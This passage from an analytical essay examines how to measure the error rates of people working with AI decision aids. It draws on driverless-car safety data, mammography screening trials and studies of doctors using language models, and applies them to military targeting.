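Scenes cause the same problem. If 47 crews watch the same 100 scenes, they make 4,700 decisions, but a single misleading scene could produce 47 mistakes. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined an AI reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average score, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Testers often neglect such corrections. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition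 Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

Showing both arms of the study the same scenes recovers some precision. Miller recommends comparing two AI models question by question because the same questions tend to be hard for both, and this reasoning also applies to crews.

### Eleven billion miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, which works out how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than people. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour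 would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

That assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so showing a 20% reduction would take less driving, 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

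Kalra and Paddock describe even these figures as optimistic, because they are based on a known and fixed human death rate. But that rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, partly because cars had improved. Soldiers' error rates are far less certain, so a military comparison would have to measure the error rates of both soldiers alone and human-machine teams.

A larger fleet shortens the test. Kalra (2016) notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks. Fleets have since driven far more than the 1.3 million miles Google's cars had covered by 2015. But this approach puts thousands of cars on the road before anyone knows whether they are safe. An army that tested an autonomous weapon this way would have to measure its error rate by counting the people it killed by mistake.

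### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so researchers can measure them with fewer observations. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) reports 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes in continuous recordings of people driving 100 cars. In a near-crash, someone had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision. Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. Adding near-crashes to the data made estimates of how dangerous each risk factor was more precise, but consistently too low.

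The method assumes that a fixed share of near misses turn into accidents. In this study, that share changed with traffic and road conditions. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes, so a near-crash is partly a sign that the last safeguard, the driver's reaction, worked.

This is a serious problem for testing military software. A drone crew has a near miss when it selects a civilian as a target and then cancels the attack. If software makes crews less likely to reconsider, near misses will fall while attacks on civilians rise. To rule this out, researchers would have to count attacks on civilians, which is what they were trying to avoid by counting near misses.

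Some traffic researchers measure how close each near miss came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend it to the point of impact. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that used this technique, called extreme value theory, to estimate crash risk in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The technique works only if crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. A crew that confidently mistakes a wedding for a meeting of fighters may never hesitate, so a curve fitted to cases where crews hesitated would not account for such mistakes.

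### Loading the test with hard cases

Researchers can also fill a test with the cases most likely to cause mistakes. Suppose one scene in 100 is hard, and crews make mistakes in 10% of hard scenes and 0.1% of easy ones. A random sample of 2,000 scenes would produce about four mistakes. A test with 1,000 hard scenes and 1,000 easy ones would produce about 101. The researchers then weight each error rate by how common that kind of scene is in real operations:

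0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

The answer depends on those weights. If 3% of real scenes are hard instead of 1%, the overall error rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. Easy scenes also contribute half of the 0.2%, and the estimate of their error rate in this test would be based on about one mistake.

Reweighting also assumes that crews treat a scene the same way however often such scenes appear. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in breast cancer screening. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. They knew the later session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer may not explain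 the whole difference. But in a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment that did not find this effect, possibly because the task was easy.

A test in which half the people on screen are fighters could therefore make crews look better at spotting fighters than they would be on a quiet patrol, and might also make them quicker to attack civilians. Weighting the results cannot correct this, because the test changes the error rates. Medical trials of AI often accept this risk. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, for example, used equal numbers of cases with and without cancer to keep the workload manageable. An army could instead copy Evans and colleagues by adding a few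 staged scenes to long simulator shifts, though this would take far more of the crews' time.

### Simulation and adversarial testing

A simulator can generate dangerous conditions as often as researchers like. In importance sampling, they make those conditions more common and then multiply each mistake by a weight:

weight = how often the conditions occur in reality / how often they occur in the simulation

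Suppose heavy dust affects one real scene in 1,000 but half of the simulated ones. Each mistake in dust then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If software makes 500 mistakes in dust in 10,000 simulated scenes, such mistakes will occur in 500 × 0.002/10,000 of real scenes, or 1 in 10,000. Random sampling would take about 5 million scenes to produce 500 of them.

This calculation is only as accurate as the simulator. If simulated dust is easier to see through than real dust, the estimate will be too low however many scenes the software processes. Importance sampling also can't reveal failures in conditions that the researchers never thought to simulate. And it suits testing the machine alone much better than testing a team, because crews can't work through millions of scenes. Replacing the crews with a computer model of how people respond to advice would assume the answer that the trial is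 meant to find.

In adversarial testing, people or programs search for cases that make the system fail. Testers might discover that fighters carrying rifles inside rolled carpets always escape detection. The army then knows what to fix, but not how often the system will fail in use. That depends on how often fighters hide rifles this way, which may change once they learn that the trick works. If testers find no failures, they may just have been less inventive than the enemy. Using the results in a comparison can also be unfair if testers spend months trying to fool the software and never try to fool the crews.

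### Pooling across forces

When a trial can't recruit enough participants, Hickey and colleagues suggest pooling data with other centers or using a combined outcome that counts several kinds of event. A combined outcome can hide the mistakes that matter most, because a large fall in minor errors could outweigh a rise in attacks on civilians.

Allied armies could pool their records, but they would need to define mistakes in the same way and look for them equally hard. An army that never visits strike sites will report fewer dead civilians than one that does. Pooling can even reverse the result when forces work in different conditions. In this example, one force operates in open desert and uses the software for most decisions, while the other operates in a city and seldom uses it:

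| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Desert force | 36 mistakes in 9,000 (0.4%) | 2 in 1,000 (0.2%) |
| City force | 30 in 1,000 (3%) | 180 in 9,000 (2%) |
| Both together | 66 in 10,000 (0.7%) | 182 in 10,000 (1.8%) |

Both forces make mistakes more often with the software, but when their figures are pooled, it appears to prevent more than half of all mistakes. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing decisions with and without the software within each force, then combining the differences.

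### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian methods reduce the testing needed by using what people already know. Before the test, analysts assign a probability to each possible error rate, then update those probabilities with the results.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to Kalra and Paddock's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before any road testing, that their car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the engineers would then need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If they are only 10% sure before testing, they need 476 million.

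The test can be shorter because the engineers start out 90% confident that the car is safe. A car only slightly more dangerous than a human driver would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while one 100 times safer would have a 99% chance. Passing the test therefore only about doubles the odds that the car is safe, from 9 to 1 (90%) to 19 to 1 (95%). If the engineers' initial confidence came from a faulty simulator, the final 95% would be wrong too. Analysts can't avoid this problem by choosing a neutral starting point. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that different supposedly neutral choices can give conflicting advice when no failures have occurred.

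Zhao and colleagues also considered whether a safe record in one city counts in another. If a company has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city and is certain the second is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing there. If it is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if it is 80% sure, another 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software, so an army that updated its targeting software every month would have to decide each time how much of the old version's record still counted.

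## What driverless and partly automated cars show

Cars supply more evidence than any other technology on what happens when machines take over dangerous decisions from people. Companies have divided driving between people and software in three ways. In a robotaxi, software drives and people in a remote center give it guidance on request. In a car with automatic emergency braking, a person drives and the software brakes if a collision is about to happen. In a partly automated car, the software steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road, ready to take over.

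### Software drives and people answer its questions

Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of people driving in the same areas:

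| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. Waymo also relies on police reports to classify these crashes, and marks the severity as unknown when it can't get one. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%. The figure for all injuries is more certain, because it uses about 180 Waymo crashes. It has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found an 80% reduction in the first 7.1 million miles.

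Waymo publishes no separate death rate because its cars haven't driven far enough to show a significant difference. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million miles to show one, and Waymo's total is still just short of that.

The human benchmark combines police crash records with official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

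Waymo then reweights the human benchmark to match where its robotaxis drive, since crash rates vary within a city. If people had six injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and did a fifth of their driving downtown, they would average two. But if robotaxis did four-fifths of their driving downtown, the fair comparison would be with a human rate of five. Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

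A second adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its figure for human drivers' injury crashes by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so its human rates for those are probably too low.

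Much of this analysis comes from Waymo itself. An interviewee in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defended the data, which are public, but agreed that outside researchers would be more credible and said that nobody else had "picked up the baton". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, has since done its own analysis.

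Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies, asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and judged 78% too minor to report. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers had failed to report. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The judgments are subjective, but the result is close to Waymo's own.

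The two benchmarks differ widely for San Francisco. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, both put the human rate at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.7 in Los Angeles, although they cover different years. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 and the IIHS one is 1.3, probably because Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's reported 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting, but its cars still had 76% fewer than the IIHS benchmark.

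Some critics accept the numbers but object to the comparison with average human drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this objection in its title. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so beating it doesn't show that the software drives better than a careful person. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how far they drive. The average is still the right baseline for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on city roads the company has mapped in advance.

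Waymo's injury figures are also lower because its cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. This can't explain the 82% fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. But empty trips add traffic, and more driving offsets some of the benefit of a lower crash rate. Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but by its own figures the margin is much larger, since its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced.

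### What the remote staff do

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). None of them watches a car continuously. When the software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question, and an agent may answer it or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the advice. Even if every agent were busy, they could help only about one car in 43 at once.

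In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff, Waymo wrote that its agents do not help avoid collisions and that the software resolves most of its own questions before an agent replies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered.

A collision in Santa Monica shows how the work was divided between a car's software and a remote human agent. The software braked a Waymo traveling at 17 mph, but the car hit a child, who had minor injuries. The remote agent then called emergency services and afterwards directed the car to the curb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

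Remote advice can also make things worse. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the agent mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. The drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus.

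*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, uses this case to question the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't estimate how many crashes those staff prevent or cause.

### A person drives and the software brakes

Automatic emergency braking gives software a much smaller role. Sensors measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the system usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond. *Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview by Mueller, reports that this combination cuts rear-end crashes in half compared with the same models without it, while a warning alone cuts them by 27%. Letting the software brake as well as warn therefore nearly doubles the reduction.

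Systems that recognize pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27%, though they can work poorly in the dark. These estimates come from studies published in 2017 and 2022. Mueller also cites research from 2025. A study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety again found far fewer rear-end crashes in cars with the technology, and insurance research linked better-rated systems to larger reductions in claims.

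Emergency braking has a smaller effect on crashes overall than on rear-end crashes, because it addresses only some types of crash. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than those without, but only 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. Careful drivers may also have been more likely to choose a car with the technology, which could account for part of the benefit.

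Drivers mostly leave automatic emergency braking on. When researchers checked more than 2,000 cars arriving at dealerships in 2023, it was on in 93%. Among cars that could warn about lane drift but not correct it, the warning was on in 57%. Emergency braking rarely intervenes, whereas a system that constantly interrupts drivers can lose its benefit because they turn it off.

By 2023, 20 carmakers had put automatic emergency braking in at least 95% of their new light vehicles for the US market. As this equipment becomes ordinary, "human alone" on the road increasingly means a human with automatic braking. People in newer cars are a tougher standard for robotaxis to beat. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out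 with Waymo. Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with modern driver assistance.

### The software steers and a person watches

Partial automation reverses the roles of driver and software. The software keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver has to notice when it fails and take over at once. In 2023, buyers could get it on more than half of new models in the United States. Much of the evidence on its safety comes from older cars, specifically Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017.

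The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, examined insurance claims for these cars. Collision warnings and emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other vehicles by 8% for the Nissans and 13% for the BMWs. Partial automation brought no significant further reduction. But insurers don't record the type of road or whether the system was on, so large numbers of minor collisions in town could hide a benefit on highways.

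Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, looked for that benefit in police crash records. She compared Rogues that had partial automation with Rogues that had only emergency braking or only lane departure prevention:

| Reduction with partial automation | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% | 43% |
| Lane departure crashes | 25% | 31% |

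Other differences between the cars or their drivers probably explain much of the reduction in crashes. Drivers seldom switch partial automation on in residential streets, and below 37 mph Nissan's steering function works only when the car is following another vehicle. If the automation were preventing the crashes, the reduction should therefore have been larger on highways. Rogues with partial automation also tended to have better headlights, and on highways in the dark their advantage in lane departure crashes grew to 43%. The BMWs with partial automation had no significant advantage in lane departure crashes.

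Cicchino found "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes, but she could have missed a modest benefit. She couldn't tell which drivers had the system on when they crashed, and most people use it only occasionally. The systems on sale now may also be better than those she studied.

Newer data haven't settled the matter. Mueller's overview, which includes news from December 2026, still says of partial automation that "we don't know if it improves safety". Waymo could provide some of the missing evidence, because it also tests its software with a trained person behind the wheel. From 2021 to 2024, its cars had 25 reportable crashes with a supervisor and 64 without one. But the company publishes mileage only for driverless cars, so nobody outside it can calculate the supervised crash rate. That rate would help show whether a supervisor makes the cars safer, provided that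 the two groups drove on similar roads with similar software versions.

Drivers may not supervise partial automation well. Mueller reports that people who regularly use it often have a false sense of security about what it can do. In other experiments she cites, people who trusted such systems too much showed automation bias, failing to intervene even when they could see a hazard in front of them.

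### Cummings's lessons for weapons

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, applies the record of driverless cars to military AI in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026). She divides their crashes in California in 2023 into four types:

| Type of failure | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
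| Possible false detection: the car brakes for something that isn't there, and a vehicle hits it from behind | 50% |
| Poor response to other people's unexpected actions | 33% |
| Missed detection of a real object | 10% |
| Bad plan despite correct detection | 7% |

According to Cummings, developers had expected missed detections and bad plans, but they learned how serious the other two problems were only after putting cars on public roads.

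Cummings's main example of an unexpected action is from a crash in San Francisco in late 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street at night and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and she fell underneath. Its motion sensors had registered a collision, but the car had no sensors to detect a person underneath. It then moved to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings thinks a human driver would have been unlikely to do this. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a crash, but here it added to the woman's injuries. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October.

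Rear-end crashes make up a larger share of injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but Waymo has fewer of them, so the larger share is weak evidence that driverless cars are dangerous. Through June 2026, Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. They accounted for about 48% of its injury crashes, compared with about 17% in the human benchmark, because other crashes fell even more. At intersections, for example, Waymo had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones, although that difference could be due to chance. Braking for obstacles that aren't there may be a real fault, but it hasn't outweighed the software's advantages.

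Waymo's record supports Cummings more strongly on unexpected failures. The school bus that the remote agent misjudged was one of several that Waymo's cars had passed in Austin since the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but more incidents followed in January. Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem. Cummings reports no injuries from these incidents, so they would not change Waymo's injury statistics. A fleet can therefore have a very low crash rate while many of its cars share a dangerous fault.

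Cummings concludes that militaries need to test AI in the physical world, because developers who use only simulation may never discover such faults. Simulation did give a useful indication of Waymo's performance. The company reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's later record on the road is consistent with these results, although the company still put cars with the school bus problem into public use.

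She recommends that governments build physical test ranges for military AI. The evidence from cars suggests these would help less than she hopes, because the surprises she describes arose over millions of miles of driving among the public. A test range can expose faults in how sensors cope with real dust or low sun. It is less likely to reproduce an event its designers haven't imagined, such as another car throwing a pedestrian into the vehicle's path.

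Her most sweeping claim is that it is false to say AI drives better than people, because "all self-driving is human-assisted driving". The companies in Markey's inquiry do all use remote staff, so nobody has shown how safe the software would be without them. However, Waymo's crash figures already include its remote agents' effects, good or bad, and the service as a whole still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The software also does the last-second braking and swerving without the agents' help.

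Cummings writes that weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight, so she doesn't argue for supervising them the way remote staff supervise driverless cars. She writes that armies must instead test AI much better before using it in weapons. This is close to Heller's proposal for human certification before an attack, though Cummings is far more pessimistic about whether current AI would pass.

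### What the division of labor explains

Emergency braking and Waymo's service both rely on software to act in the last second before a collision. A driver with emergency braking still does all the driving and doesn't spend long periods watching a machine work. Waymo's remote agents answer specific questions and then move on to another car. Partial automation requires a person to stay alert while the software performs well for hours, then notice a failure and correct it within seconds. A soldier who supervises a mostly reliable weapon has the same task.

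The division of labor can't explain all the differences between the three records. Waymo uses more expensive sensors than ordinary cars and newer software than the Nissans and BMWs, and it chooses where its cars drive. The fairest comparison is among the Nissans, because researchers could compare cars that had only emergency braking with similar cars that also had partial automation. Emergency braking clearly helped, but letting the software do more of the driving added no clear benefit.

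No person approves a Waymo car's decision to turn, brake or continue, or watches in case it is wrong. For nearly all of the decisions that cause or prevent a crash, Waymo's record is therefore a comparison of the machine alone with the human alone. It shows that software can outperform ordinary drivers on mapped city streets when it can stop and ask for help, but it isn't evidence for an army's policy of making an operator approve every target. Waymo's unpublished mileage from supervised tests might help to show whether a supervisor would have prevented some of the remaining crashes or caused new ones.

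## What medicine shows

In medicine, as in most military decision-support systems, software usually advises and a person decides. Unlike the evidence on cars, the medical evidence includes randomized trials of this arrangement. A few of these trials count grave errors such as missed cancers, but most score doctors' answers about written descriptions of patients.

### Cancers that screening missed

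In Sweden's breast screening program, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that compared this practice with AI-supported reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods.

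In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Some count as mistakes because a radiologist could have seen the tumor. Others grew after the mammogram, so no reader could have found them. Including these cases makes it harder to detect a change in the number of mistakes.

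| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning.

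In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI passed the test for non-inferiority. The result does not prove a reduction, because the interval includes no change. About 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with about 93 in the other group, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. AusDoc's headline, that AI "cuts" these cancers by 12%, is therefore too strong. By the standard formula for comparing two error rates, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true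 reduction of that size.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for tumors that would never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

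MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most mammograms. No arm of the trial used the software alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist, told Science Media Centre Spain (*A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026) that the trial covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience.

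Screening programs elsewhere have reported similar gains in detection. In Germany, AI-supported screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, and called back about as many women for further tests. Denmark's detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025). Neither program randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so other differences could explain part of the improvement.

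People who use software can do better on average but worse when the software fails. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have treated the absence of an AI mark as a sign that the breast was healthy. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI failures, which are much rarer in ordinary screening.

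### Diagnosis with language models

Diagnosing a patient is more open-ended than reading a mammogram. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American doctors on up to six difficult written cases in an hour. All could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final diagnosis and their proposed next steps.

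Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was two points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30).

Part of that gap may come from how people used GPT-4. The researchers refined the instructions they gave it when it worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 doctors had used such a model at most once. The study also favored GPT-4 because other doctors had already examined the patients, chosen the tests and written down the results, so it never had to decide what to ask or look for.

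A later trial by Goh and colleagues tested decisions about patients' care instead of diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than doctors without it, but did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to close the gap between the doctors and the model by changing how they worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's and explain where the two disagreed. The 70 doctors worked on the same six cases as before. Some saw the AI's analysis before forming their own, while others wrote down their answers first and then revised them.

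| Who produced the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors in both arrangements did better than unaided doctors. The three-point difference between the arrangements was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

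The AI's tendency to repeat the doctor's diagnoses may help to explain this, because it makes the AI less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses only 3% of the time when it answered first, but 48% of the time when the doctor did, even though its instructions were to ignore the doctor's answers while making its own analysis.

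The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The 75% comes from the initial answers of doctors who knew they would get the AI's help afterwards, so they may have tried less hard. They also had a second look at each case, which might have improved their answers even without AI.

The results on grave errors are encouraging but indirect. Both arrangements reduced the number of very low scores. Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. Nearly all the drops were one point out of four. But the scoring did not give extra weight to missing a disease that could kill the patient.

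### Why doctors change their minds

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that an AI made by itself. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors again did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone.

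| Doctor's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

The doctors switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and CORA was right. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. If they had always chosen the correct answer when either had it, their accuracy would have been 94%. In the remaining 44 cases, both the doctor and CORA were wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened only about 27 times, so the doctors and CORA tended to get the same questions wrong.

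Citations made the doctors more willing to accept both good and bad advice. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought none of its sources supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported it kept their own in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

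In all, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The tool would do more harm than good only if the average new mistake did nearly five times as much harm as the average correction prevented. The study has no severity scores, so it can't rule this out.

Showing the reasoning behind an answer may help people judge it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and varied the kind of GPT-4 output they saw. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2). An answer with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Some of the difference could be due to GPT-4 itself, which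 got 16 of the 20 diagnoses right when it explained its steps and 15 when it didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from explanations in their meta-analysis, so their value may depend on whether the reader has the expertise and time to check them.

Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or other models much weaker than the best available in late 2026. CORA's answers for the doctors came from Llama-4 Scout, a model whose weights anyone can download. When Chanda and colleagues' system used GPT-5 instead, it got 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions right.

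### Deliberately wrong advice

AI mistakes can be rare, so some researchers insert them on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

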